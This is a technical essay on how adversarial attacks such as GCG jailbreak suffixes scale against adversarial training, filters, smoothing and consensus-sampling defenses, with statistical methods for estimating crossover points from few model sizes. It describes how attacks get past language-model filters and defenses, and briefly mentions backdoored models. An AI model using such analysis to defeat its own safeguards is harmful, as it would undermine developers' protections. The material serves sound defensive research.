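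Unlike the argument from long prompts, this argument gives a high floor against an attacker with limited resources, because harmful prompts take about as much computation to generate as harmless ones. But it applies only when the filter can use much less computation than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold for any polynomial-time filter, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

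The result for output filters holds even when the filter has more compute than the model, but it relies on a definition of harm constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues call their constructed models' behavior contrived, although they argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

It is therefore uncertain whether the theorems apply to real systems. They prove that some models defeat filters, but an ordinary chatbot may not be one of those models. They also don't limit what adversarial training can achieve, because it changes the model itself. They are most relevant to a developer who keeps the same small filter while the model behind it grows. A scaling curve for such a system should vary the filter's compute along with the model's.

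### How attack success could reach zero

Whether theory implies a nonzero floor can depend on the limits placed on the attacker. An earlier study of simplified transformers found that changing one example in the prompt was always enough for an attack to succeed, provided the change could be arbitrarily large. Fu and colleagues limited the size of each change and found that, for a fixed attack length, the part of their error bound that depends on the attack shrinks toward zero as the training attacks get longer. A floor therefore isn't inevitable in that simplified setting.

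Removing knowledge avoids the argument from long prompts more directly. A model that never learned a fact has no component that can supply it, so α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The attacker would have to put the fact in the prompt or get the model to work it out. Teaching the model to refuse only makes α smaller. Removal doesn't help a spam filter, because the attacker wants a wrong label, not information.

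Another approach, called smoothing, is to run the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combine the results. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general theoretical analysis of such defenses and a method that also repairs the altered prompts. The simplest way to combine results is a majority vote. If an attack has a 30% chance of working on each altered copy, it succeeds about 8% of the time against a vote of 11 copies and about 0.001% of the time against a vote of 101. But if the chance per copy is 60%, it succeeds 98% of the time against 101 copies.

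Adding copies therefore drives attack success to zero only for prompts that work on fewer than half of the copies. If an attacker with a fixed budget can find prompts that work on more than half for, say, 5% of targets, attack success levels off at 5%, because adding copies doesn't make such prompts harder to find. The developer would have to improve the underlying model to get below this floor.

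Abstention gives a different kind of guarantee. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines k models, of which at least s should be safe, without needing to know which ones. Its algorithm draws an answer from a random model and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models give it a similar probability. After R failed tries, it abstains. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

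If that average is one in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. The algorithm abstains more often when the models agree less. If each of the 10 tries has a 30% chance of acceptance, it abstains on about 3% of prompts, but if the chance is 5%, it abstains on about 60%. The guarantee doesn't create a nonzero floor, since its limit falls to zero along with the risk of the safest models. But jailbreaks often work on many models at once. If one raises the risk to 20% in all of them, the limit for R = 10 is 200%, which guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against backdoors planted in a few models.

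*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it never abstains, partly by identifying models that are unsafe for a given task. This makes the system more useful, but it can no longer abstain when every model fails, which is the only safe response in that case.

Ideally for defenders, the compute needed to break a defense would grow faster than the compute needed to build it. Encryption has this property against an attacker who tries every key, because each extra bit of key length adds very little work for the user but doubles the search. None of these theorems proves anything similar for adversarial training, and the measured slopes below 1 suggest that the compute needed to break it grows more slowly than the compute needed to build it.

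## Calculating where attacker and defender curves cross

Howe and colleagues compare attackers with defenders by plotting the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate against defense compute. Their main plot covers Pythia classifiers on Spam at a success rate of 2%, with one line for each of nine model sizes from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Each point on a line is a copy of the model saved during adversarial training.

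1. They attack each copy with GCG and record the success rate after every iteration.
2. They find the two consecutive iterations between which the rate passes 2% and interpolate linearly. If the rate is 1.2% after five iterations and 2.8% after six (illustrative numbers), the attack needs 5.5 iterations.
3. They convert the iterations to FLOPs per attacked example.
4. They plot the result against the defense compute used up to that point. Both quantities are fractions of the model's pretraining compute, and both axes are logarithmic.

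Every line had a slope below 1, so doubling both sides' compute favors the attacker. But larger models had higher lines, so using the same fraction of pretraining compute for defense protected them more. The researchers conclude that if this trend continues, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending as models grow. They don't estimate how large the models would have to be.

Earlier accounts of the work were more favorable to the defender. In an October 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Gleave (2024) described attack compute as rising in proportion to defense compute, which is a slope of 1. An earlier version of the study, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), used a 5% target on IMDB and found rough parity for some tasks and model sizes and an attacker advantage for others.

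Problems with the interpolation at either end of a line can distort its slope. If an attack on an undefended model succeeds 20% of the time after its first iteration, the procedure estimates that it reached 2% after a tenth of an iteration, which no attacker could run. That estimate is too low and makes the line too steep. If an attack never reaches 2% within its iteration limit, the procedure returns no value. Leaving such points out removes the most robust copies and makes the line too flat.

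### Three meanings of "crossover"

In the simplest sense, the curves cross where an attack on one example takes as much compute as the whole defense. The measurements are far from that point. The plot's axes run from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of pretraining compute for defense and from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ for attack, which suggests that the attacker needs about 10,000 times less compute than the defender. The dashed lines on the plot have a slope of 1 at various heights and don't mark equal compute, so a constant-success line can cross one while attack and defense compute are still far apart.

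With a slope below 1, adding defense compute moves a model further from the point where attacker and defender use equal compute. Suppose that a billion-parameter Pythia model has a slope of 0.7, and that the attacker needs a thousandth of the defense compute when defense takes 0.1% of pretraining compute. The two would use equal compute only if defense compute were 10¹⁰ times smaller, or about 180 million FLOPs, which is less than a tenth of what the model uses to process one token.

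A crossover can also mean the point where the slope reaches 1. From there, the attacker's advantage stops growing when both sides increase compute at the same rate, but any existing advantage remains. Even at a slope of 1.1, closing a thousandfold gap would take 10³⁰ times as much defense compute.

Howe and colleagues' conditional claim is about a third kind of crossover, in which the ratio of attack to defense compute rises as models grow until it passes 1. This can happen even if each line's slope stays below 1.

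### How the cost ratio changes with model size

Suppose the lines are straight and parallel, and shift upward steadily with model size. Then

log A = s·log D + g·log N + k

where A is attack compute per example and D is defense compute, both as fractions of pretraining compute, and N is model size. The slope s applies within one model size, g is the effect of size, and k is a constant.

The developer also has to decide how D changes with size. If D grows as Nᵐ, then log D = m·log N plus a constant, and substituting this gives

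log A = (s·m + g)·log N + constant

Subtracting log D gives the cost ratio:

A/D ∝ N^(g − (1−s)·m)

The ratio moves in the defender's favor only if m is below g/(1−s). The next table starts from a thousandfold attacker advantage and uses the illustrative values s = 0.7 and g = 0.2, which give a threshold of 0.67.

| Growth of defense fraction (m) | Attack fraction grows as | A/D grows as | Increase in model size needed for parity |
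|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N^0.20 | N^0.20 | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | N^0.55 | N^0.05 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.67 | N^0.67 | constant | never |
| 1 | N^0.90 | N^−0.10 | never; the gap widens |

At m = 0.5 the trend favors the defender, but reaching parity requires increasing model size by a factor of 10^60. A model that started with a billion parameters would then have more parameters than the Earth has atoms. The assumption about spending would fail much sooner. If defense starts at 0.1% of pretraining compute, it would use as much compute as pretraining once model size had grown by a factor of 10^6.

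The cost ratio measures efficiency, and a developer would be mistaken to maximize it. In the table, the ratio is worst at m = 1, but attacks also become hardest there, where a tenfold larger model raises the attack fraction eightfold, compared with 1.6-fold at m = 0.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed to train the larger model, which is fair if the developer would have built it anyway. Training a larger model only for robustness is a poor choice. In the 2024 version of the study, the best result from size alone cut GCG's success rate on IMDB from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training with less than 2% of pretraining compute cut attack success from 95% to 2%.

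### What the data say about the effect of size

Canale's reanalysis lets us estimate g relative to s. Canale held the number of GCG iterations fixed, which for Pythia is roughly the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size, so A is constant. The defense compute needed to reduce attack success on Spam to 10% fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% at 2.6 billion parameters, scaling as N^−0.40. With A constant, the formula gives 0 = −0.40·s + g, so g = 0.40·s.

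The same calculation works for Canale's other results. The last column assumes s = 0.7.

| Task and test | Exponent of the defense fraction | Implied g |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 10% target, 128 iterations | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| Spam, 5% target, 128 iterations | −0.42 | 0.29 |
| Spam, 20% target, 128 iterations | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| Spam, 10% target, 32 or 64 iterations | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| WordLength, 10% target, 128 iterations | −0.51 | 0.36 |
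| PasswordMatch, 10% target, 128 iterations | −0.60 | 0.42 |
| IMDB, 10% target, 128 iterations | −0.65 | 0.46 |

All these estimates have wide intervals, but in every one size helps. If the developer holds the defense fraction fixed, closing a thousandfold gap would take a model about 10^11 times as large using the first row's estimate, and still about four million times as large using the last row's.

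The value of g/s alone doesn't determine whether the ratio improves when the defense fraction grows. If g = 0.40·s, the threshold for m is 0.4 at a slope of 0.5, 0.93 at 0.7 and 3.6 at 0.9. A developer whose defense fraction grows in proportion to model size would lose ground in the first two cases and gain in the third. Canale notes that the smallest models' different training schedule plausibly inflated their defense compute, so the estimates of g may be too high.

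### Fractions and raw FLOPs

Howe and colleagues also draw the lines in raw FLOPs, where the effect of size looks larger. To convert, multiply A and D by pretraining compute P. The formula becomes

log A_raw = s·log D_raw + (1−s)·log P + g·log N + k

For Pythia, P is proportional to N, so the effect of size rises from g to g + 1 − s, or from 0.2 to 0.5 with the illustrative values.

The extra 0.3 would appear even if g were zero. All model sizes would then share one line when plotted as fractions, but their lines in raw FLOPs would spread apart by N^0.3. A reader who saw only the FLOP plot might conclude that larger models make better use of adversarial training.

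The choice of units doesn't change the slopes or the ratio A/D, because pretraining compute cancels. It doesn't change the crossover either, provided the assumption about the defender's spending is converted too. A raw budget that grows as N^0.5 is a fraction of pretraining compute that shrinks as N^−0.5, so "defense grows as the square root of model size" means something different in each unit.

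The adjustment is larger for families in which bigger models train on more text. If training text grows in proportion to model size N, pretraining compute grows as N², and the difference between the two scales is 2·(1−s), or 0.6 in the example.

### Changing the target, the attack or the number of targets

The 2% target understates the compute needed for a successful attack, because the vertical axis shows the compute for an attempt with only a one-in-fifty chance of success. An attacker who tries many different examples at that strength uses 50 times as much compute per success. Measured per success, a thousandfold attacker advantage shrinks to twentyfold, and with g = 0.2 and a fixed defense fraction, reaching parity requires model size to grow by 6.5 orders of magnitude instead of 15.

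The target success rate can determine whether the slope is above or below 1. If adversarial training only shifts the logit line, the constant-success lines for all targets are parallel. But in the 2024 version of their paper, Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training also flattened the logit line on Spam.

Suppose a hundredfold increase in defense compute multiplies the attack compute needed for 2% success by 25, a log-log slope of 0.7, and also halves the logit slope from 1 to 0.5. Raising success from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, which takes 49 times the attack compute before the defense increase and about 2,400 times afterward. The attack compute needed for 50% success therefore rises by a factor of about 1,200, a log-log slope of 1.5. If both sides then increase compute by the same factor, the attacker gains ground at a 2% success target but loses ground at a 50% target.

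The defender usually does worse when the test attack differs from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues report lower slopes in this case, for example when GCG puts its tokens 90% of the way through the text. Larger models were more robust to this change, so g could be higher for this attack even though s is lower. When the tokens are at the start of the text, the slope is close to zero and the cost ratio scales as N^(g−m), so almost any increase in the defense fraction makes the ratio worse for the defender.

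Attacks that transfer from another model don't fit the formula well. The compute they need depends on the size of the model the attacker searches on, so it doesn't have to rise with the size of the target. Their success also leveled off in the test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, so no constant-success line exists above that level.

Unless an attack is reusable, the attacker's total compute is proportional to the number of targets T, so an attacker who needs a thousandth of the defender's compute for one target needs as much as the defender for 1,000. If attackers also pursue more targets on larger models, so that T grows as Nᵘ, the exponent of the ratio of attacker to defender compute increases by u. This would help the defender in terms of total compute, but the defender would also have to withstand more attacks.

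Larger models may also be more rewarding to attack. Gleave suggested, as a judgment rather than a measured result, that this roughly cancels the extra difficulty of attacking them. The cost ratio leaves out this reward, although an attacker weighs the cost of an attack against the value of success and has no reason to care how much the defender spent.

### What offense-defense theory predicts

In international security, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) had already examined how the balance changes as both sides invest more. It describes a conflict by a function F(A, D), the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. One of its measures of the balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacker investment that achieves a chosen level of success. Howe and colleagues' plot gives this ratio, D/A,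 for a success rate of 2%. On a line with slope s, the ratio scales as D^(1−s), so if the slope is below 1, rising investment on both sides favors offense.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many conflicts, growth favors offense at first and defense later. Their cybersecurity example has V undiscovered software vulnerabilities. Attacker and defender search independently, each unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold this many vulnerabilities that the defender has missed:

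A·(V − D)/V

Holding this at one gives a constant-success line, A = V/(V − D), whose slope on logarithmic axes is D/(V − D). With V = 10, it looks like this:

| Defender's effort D | Attacker's effort needed | D/A | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The slope reaches 1 when the defender has found half of the vulnerabilities. In this model, slopes below 1 would mean only that defenders haven't yet invested enough, and each line should bend upward as they invest more.

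Howe and colleagues describe a different route to a defender's advantage. In their data, the favorable shift comes from moving to a larger model. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technological changes that alter what a given investment achieves from changes that only increase investment, and moving to a larger model at least alters what a given investment achieves. Upward shifts between model sizes are therefore not evidence that more adversarial training will eventually favor defense at any one size.

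The later, defensive phase depends on saturation, meaning that the defender can eventually cover every vulnerability. This is possible, at least in principle, for software with a fixed set of bugs. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes, so adversarial training can cover them only if each example protects against a great many others. The GCG-trained classifiers' resistance to BEAST suggests that this happens for tokens at the end of the text, but their failure against tokens at the start shows that much can remain uncovered. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave argues that covering the possible inputs with adversarial examples gets exponentially harder as the amount of text a model can read grows.

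Without saturation, growth can favor offense indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is missile defense, where each interceptor has a chance P of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting. The expected number of hits is

Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their missiles, the number of hits doubles. Holding the number of hits fixed gives a constant-success line with slope x/(1+x), where x is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the defense multiplies the number of missiles the attacker needs. The slope is 0.70 when that factor is 10 and 0.87 when it is 1,000, and it approaches 1 without reaching it as the factor grows.

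Both models are compatible with slopes that are below 1 and with slopes that rise toward 1 as defense increases. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to continue adversarial training on one language model until its slope either passes 1 or stalls just below it. Small language models are the practical choice because each round of training takes little compute, but the test attack would need a much higher iteration limit to capture the most informative points.

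## Stating the uncertainty when there are few model sizes

Researchers can test a saved model on as many attacked emails as they like, but Pythia comes in only ten sizes. So any claim about how robustness changes with model size, including the value of g in the crossover formula, uses at most ten data points, and usually fewer.

### Why more prompts hardly help

Suppose researchers measure the defense compute needed to reach 10% attack success at five model sizes and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. The points will miss the line partly because each success rate is estimated from a limited number of prompts, and testing more prompts reduces this error. They will also miss it because the models themselves differ. One size may have had a lucky random seed or a learning rate that happened to suit it, and testing more prompts doesn't reduce the scatter this causes.

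For example, if the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of compute, and the sampling error is independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.54. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the sampling error, which lowers the total to 0.51 and narrows the interval for the slope by about 5%. Testing ten model sizes instead of five over the same range narrows the interval by 43%.

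The choice of prompts adds substantial uncertainty when few of them are independent. Every model is tested on the same prompts, so an unrepresentative set can change the slope of the fitted line, and adding model sizes won't average this error out. In the pilot on Qwen2.5, Canale measured how much training it took to stop models from agreeing with whatever view the user had stated. The 2,000 test items came from only 55 questions, and allowing for the choice of questions widened the interval for the scaling exponent from 0.52–1.27 to 0.30–1.49.

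### The half-width of a slope

For m model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over R factors of ten, Canale gives the 95% interval as the estimated slope plus or minus

h = t·σ / √S, where S = (R·ln 10)²·m(m+1) / (12(m−1))

The residual spread σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the measurements around the line. S is larger when the model sizes are farther apart. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom, and it is large when m is small because σ is estimated from the same few points.

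With five sizes spanning a factor of 100, t is 3.18 and S is 13.3, so h = 0.87σ. The last column below uses σ = 0.59, the spread in Canale's fit to the Spam data. With that spread, the compute a typical run needed differed from the line's prediction by a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

| Sizes over two factors of ten | Half-width | Half-width if σ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9σ | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.25σ | 0.74 |
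| 5 | 0.87σ | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.63σ | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50σ | 0.29 |

A half-width of 0.51 is very wide for an exponent. An estimate of 0.60 would have an interval from 0.09 to 1.11. Over that interval, the defense compute needed for a model a thousand times larger could rise by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 2,100.

With five sizes, a half-width of 0.1 would require a σ of 0.11, so the compute at each size would have to be within about 11% of the line. If σ stays at 0.59, the same half-width would require about 76 sizes, far more than any model family has. Widening the range is more practical, because the half-width is inversely proportional to R. Five sizes spanning four factors of ten give the same precision as about 12 sizes spanning two.

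### Canale's reanalysis of the Pythia data

Canale's October 2026 reanalysis of the data from Howe and colleagues gives the most careful estimate so far of how the compute needed for robustness grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis code and decision rule before looking at any outcome.

The main analysis uses eight Pythia classifiers on the Spam task, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The largest is made from the model labeled 2.8 billion. Each size is run with two different seeds, giving 16 runs. For each run, the analysis measures the defense compute used until the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack first falls to 10% or less. The rate must still be at or below 10% at the next checkpoint tested, and accuracy on clean emails must stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

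Howe and colleagues tested checkpoints only every few rounds, so the exact cost is unknown. If attack success is 14% after round 8 and 7% after round 12 (illustrative numbers), the model reached 10% somewhere in between. Statisticians call this interval censoring. Canale fits the line k + b·ln N to the logarithm of the cost by maximum likelihood, and a run whose cost lies between L and U contributes the probability

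Φ((ln U − k − b·ln N)/σ) − Φ((ln L − k − b·ln N)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using U as the exact cost would overstate every cost, and by more where the checkpoints are further apart. The largest models trained for only five rounds, so going from one round to the next can more than double their total compute. A run that never reached the target would contribute the probability of a cost above the last value tested. All 16 runs reached it.

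For Spam, the cost grows as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. Canale also calculated a wider interval because the reanalysis has eight parts (four tasks, each with two kinds of training attack). If eight 95% intervals are independent, the chance that at least one misses its true value is 34%. Simultaneous intervals keep that chance to 5%, and the one for Spam runs from 0.30 to 0.89.

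Canale's rule classifies a result as "scaling helps" if this wider interval lies entirely below 0.9. The cost then grows clearly more slowly than pretraining compute, which is proportional to model size for Pythia. The upper end of the interval for Spam is 0.01 below this threshold.

That margin is too thin given how the interval was calculated. For 16 independent runs spread over this range, the half-width formula gives about 0.17, close to the reported 0.18, so the calculation appears to treat the two runs at each size as independent. But two runs at the same size share an architecture, a pretrained starting point and a training schedule, so they may deviate from the line by similar amounts. If their deviations were always identical, there would in effect be only eight observations. The half-width would then rise to about 0.27, giving an interval from 0.33 to 0.87, and the simultaneous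 interval would extend just above 1. The runs at each size are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent. Canale's own protocol for future studies recommends resampling by size for this reason.

The estimate is fairly stable. Leaving out one size at a time gives exponents from 0.55 to 0.66, so no single size determines the result. Fitting the two seeds separately gives 0.65 and 0.55. Excluding embedding parameters from the model size, which are a large share of a small model's parameters, lowers the exponent to 0.45. None of these ranges is a confidence interval. Leaving out one of the eight sizes shows how much the estimate depends on that size, but each fit reuses the same measurements for the other seven.

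The other tasks give lower exponents.

| Task | Sizes | Runs | Exponent | 95% interval | Simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| IMDB | 7 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 33 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| WordLength | 7 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

WordLength has the most runs and the widest 95% interval. PasswordMatch has twice as many runs as Spam, but its interval is only slightly narrower. The tasks also differ in how much their runs scatter, so this isn't a clean comparison, but extra runs at the same sizes clearly didn't add much precision.

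An exponent of 0.5 lies inside all four simultaneous intervals, so the data don't show that the exponent differs between tasks. Of the four tasks, Canale leaves only WordLength undetermined. Models trained against random tokens never reached the target, so they have no exponent to estimate.

### Why the exponent may be too low

Canale thinks it plausible that the smaller models' schedule, which had more rounds and a slower rise in attack strength, inflated their costs. If so, it raised the left end of the line and made the slope too shallow. For example, if the schedule doubled the cost at the smallest size and the effect shrank steadily to nothing at the largest, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude larger, it would lower the fitted exponent by 0.12, from a true value of 0.72 to 0.60.

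The direction of this bias is not certain, because the model learns less from weak attacks but they also take less compute to find. A search with 13 iterations uses about a fifth as much compute as one with 64. Weak attacks raised the amount of compute the small models needed only if the loss in learning outweighed this saving.

A direct check is to fit only the four smallest sizes, which share a schedule. If the schedule had biased the full fit downward, we would expect this fit to give a higher exponent. It gives a lower one, 0.25, but the interval (−0.37 to 0.87) is so wide that it rules out very little. Halving the number of sizes also halved the range they span, to 1.2 orders of magnitude, and both changes widen the interval. Training all eight sizes on one schedule would be much more informative.

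A second reason is that the total cost may be a sum of power laws with different exponents. Canale's theorem on such sums implies that a straight line fitted to small models then underestimates the cost for every larger model. The line's slope is a weighted average of the local slopes within the measured range. The local slope keeps rising as the fastest-growing term makes up more of the total, so the fitted slope is lower than the local slope at the top of the range, and the gap widens beyond it.

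For example, suppose the cost is 0.95·n^0.5 + 0.05·n, where n is model size relative to the smallest model tested. The linear term is only 5% of the cost at n = 1. With eight sizes spanning 2.5 orders of magnitude, the fitted exponent is 0.60, the same as for Spam, and every point is within about 10% of the fitted line. Real runs scatter by a factor of 1.8, which would hide the curvature. But for a model a thousand times larger than the largest one tested, the true cost is about 500 times the cost at the top of the range, while an exponent of 0.60 predicts about 64 times.

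The theorem doesn't apply if some parts level off or disappear in larger models. A fit to small models could then overestimate the cost.

Canale's pilot shows how hard it is to tell real steepening from noise. For risky stated dispositions, the exponent of 0.48 rises to 0.71 if the fit starts at 3 billion parameters, as a sum of power laws would predict. The number of training examples needed to correct agreement with the user also seemed to rise sharply, with a local slope of 4.1 between 32 and 72 billion parameters. That rise came from a single run at 72 billion, which needed 2,048 to 4,096 examples. Canale added two more seeds at that size, and both needed only 128 to 256.

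### Carrying the uncertainty into a crossover

The exponent of 0.60 describes how much compute it takes to defend models of different sizes against an attack of fixed strength. It isn't an estimate of a crossover, which also depends on how much more compute the attacker needs as defense increases.

An exponent b for the defense cost implies g = (1 − b)·s, where s is the slope of the constant-success line. If s is exactly 0.7, Canale's 95% interval for b puts g between 0.15 and 0.41, and the simultaneous interval puts it between 0.08 and 0.49.

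To illustrate how such a range affects a crossover, we can assume s = 0.7, a defense fraction that grows as the square root of model size (m = 0.5), and an attacker who starts with a thousandfold advantage. The cost ratio then grows as N^(g − 0.15), so N must grow by 3/(g − 0.15) factors of ten to reach parity.

| g | Exponent of the cost ratio | Factors of ten in model size until parity |
|---|---|---|
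| 0.05 | −0.10 | never |
| 0.15 | 0 | never |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 15 |

If g is between 0.05 and 0.35, parity comes after at least 15 tenfold increases in parameters, or never. The middle of the range, 0.20, gives 60 tenfold increases, but reporting 60 with an error bar would be misleading because raising g by 0.05 halves the answer and lowering it by 0.05 makes the crossover disappear. Even the most favorable case requires a model with 10¹⁵ times as many parameters, so the practical conclusion in this example is the same across this range of g.

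The answer also depends on the slope s. With b fixed at 0.60 and the other assumptions unchanged, raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the answer from 75 factors of ten to 14.

### Intervals for a ratio

The crossover behaves this way because it is a ratio, the starting gap divided by an uncertain slope. When the slope could be close to zero, the ratio could be enormous. The standard solution is Fieller's theorem, which works backward from a test. Let the estimated gap be A with standard error u, and the estimated slope B with standard error v, with independent errors. A candidate ratio ρ is compatible with the data if A − ρB is not significantly different from zero:

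(A − ρB)² ≤ t²·(u² + ρ²v²)

This is a quadratic inequality in ρ, and the coefficient of ρ² is B² − t²v². If B is significantly different from zero, that coefficient is positive and the compatible values form an ordinary, though usually lopsided, interval. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to these limits, explains that the set is unbounded if B is not significantly different from zero. The set then excludes only a limited range of values, or none.

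Suppose the gap is 3 ± 0.3 factors of ten, the slope is 0.10 and t is 2. The estimated crossover is then 30 factors of ten away.

| Standard error of the slope | Crossover, in factors of ten |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 18 to 76 |
| 0.06 | at least 13, or never |

In the first row, the interval extends 12 below the estimate and 46 above it. In the second row, the compatible values are those above 13 or below about −150. A negative value would mean that parity lies at a smaller model size and that the gap widens as models grow.

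The usual shortcut of combining the relative errors would give 30 ± 36 for the second row. That range excludes a crossover after 100 factors of ten, which the data can't rule out, yet it looks like an ordinary, if imprecise, estimate. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount.

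### The Chinchilla interval

The best-known interval that was far too narrow comes from language model training. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide training compute between a larger model and more text, and used the answer to train Chinchilla. In one of their three methods, they fitted the loss with E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under this formula, the best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), which is another ratio of uncertain slopes. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent.

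*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula. The new exponent is 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and its 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the width of the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

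The cause was a mistake in the software settings. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it, which made the error so small that the optimizer stopped early. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. The optimizer stopped early on those fits too, so the fitted values barely moved from where they started, and this made the interval narrow.

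A later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), extracted the data again and found an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by using a common shortcut, starting every refit from the original solution.

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla itself, in line with their other two methods and with the corrected fit. The main conclusion was still sound because those other methods supported it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the guidance holds up. A robustness study with one method and eight model sizes has no other estimates to check its fit against.

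The half-width formula would be a quick way to check the bootstrap code. If a slope's bootstrap interval is much narrower than the formula gives for the number of model sizes and the visible scatter, the code probably has a bug.

### A procedure for few sizes

1. **Resample whole sizes.** Draw sizes at random with replacement, and keep all the runs at each size together. Then draw one random set of test cases and use it for every model, because the models share their test cases. Find the cost of reaching the target again and refit from fresh starting values. With only five sizes, about 10% of the resamples contain at most two different ones, and the interval tends to be too narrow. It is safer to calculate the interval from the formula as well and report the wider one.

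2. **Vary the functional form.** Refit each candidate curve in every resample, because resampling with a single formula can't reveal that the formula is wrong. Different constants in the same formula can cause the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of language model losses and looked for fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that came from poor optimization, since the standard fits missed the best possible fitting error by 2% to 180%. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best one still differed by a factor of 75. Their algorithm finds the full range of predictions among nearly optimal fits. This range isn't a confidence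 interval, because the 1% cutoff has no connection to the noise in the data, but it shows when a single fitted curve is arbitrary.

3. **Include judge error.** Classifiers don't need this step, but chatbots do. If the judge flags a share r of all responses, a share f of harmless ones and a share d of harmful ones, the true success rate is (r − f)/(d − f). Each resample should draw new values of f and d from the hand-labeled responses at that model size. Suppose the judge flags 3% of responses, catches every harmful one, and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 harmless responses in the labeled sample. The 95% interval for f runs from 0.2% to 7%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.8%. At low success rates, this can easily matter more than the seeds or the number of prompts.

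4. **Report a range, and count the resamples with no crossover.** Calculate the crossover separately in each resample and record "never" as a valid result. Dropping those cases would make the crossover look more certain and closer than it is. Averaging is no better, because a few resamples with slopes near zero would dominate the mean. In the example with a slope of 0.10 ± 0.06, about 5% of resamples would have no crossover at all. A researcher could report the estimate as "30 factors of ten, at least 13, possibly never".

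## Checking an extrapolated curve against held-out results and deployed models

Resampling shows how much a forecast could vary, but researchers need results from beyond the fitted range to check whether it is right. The easiest source is data they already have. They can hold out the largest models or attack budgets, fit the curve to the rest and compare its prediction with the held-out results.

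### Running a fair test

Researchers have to choose the formula, the fitting method and the quantity to predict before they look at the held-out results. Otherwise, they can pick a formula because it happens to match those results. The held-out points also have to lie at the end of the range. Leaving out one size at a time, as Canale did to check the Spam exponent, mostly tests interpolation, because six of the eight sizes lie between two others.

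The prediction needs an interval, and it should cover a new model, not just the fitted line. On natural logarithms, with the symbols of the half-width formula, the interval for a new model is the predicted value plus or minus

t·σ·√(1 + 1/m + d²/S)

where d is the distance from the new model's size to the average size. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line. With five sizes spanning a factor of 100 and the Spam scatter of σ = 0.59, the interval for a model ten times larger than the largest one runs from 1/23 of the predicted compute to 23 times as much. An interval for the line alone would use a factor of 12. Since almost any result would fall inside a range that wide, a held-out test with five sizes can detect only a gross failure.

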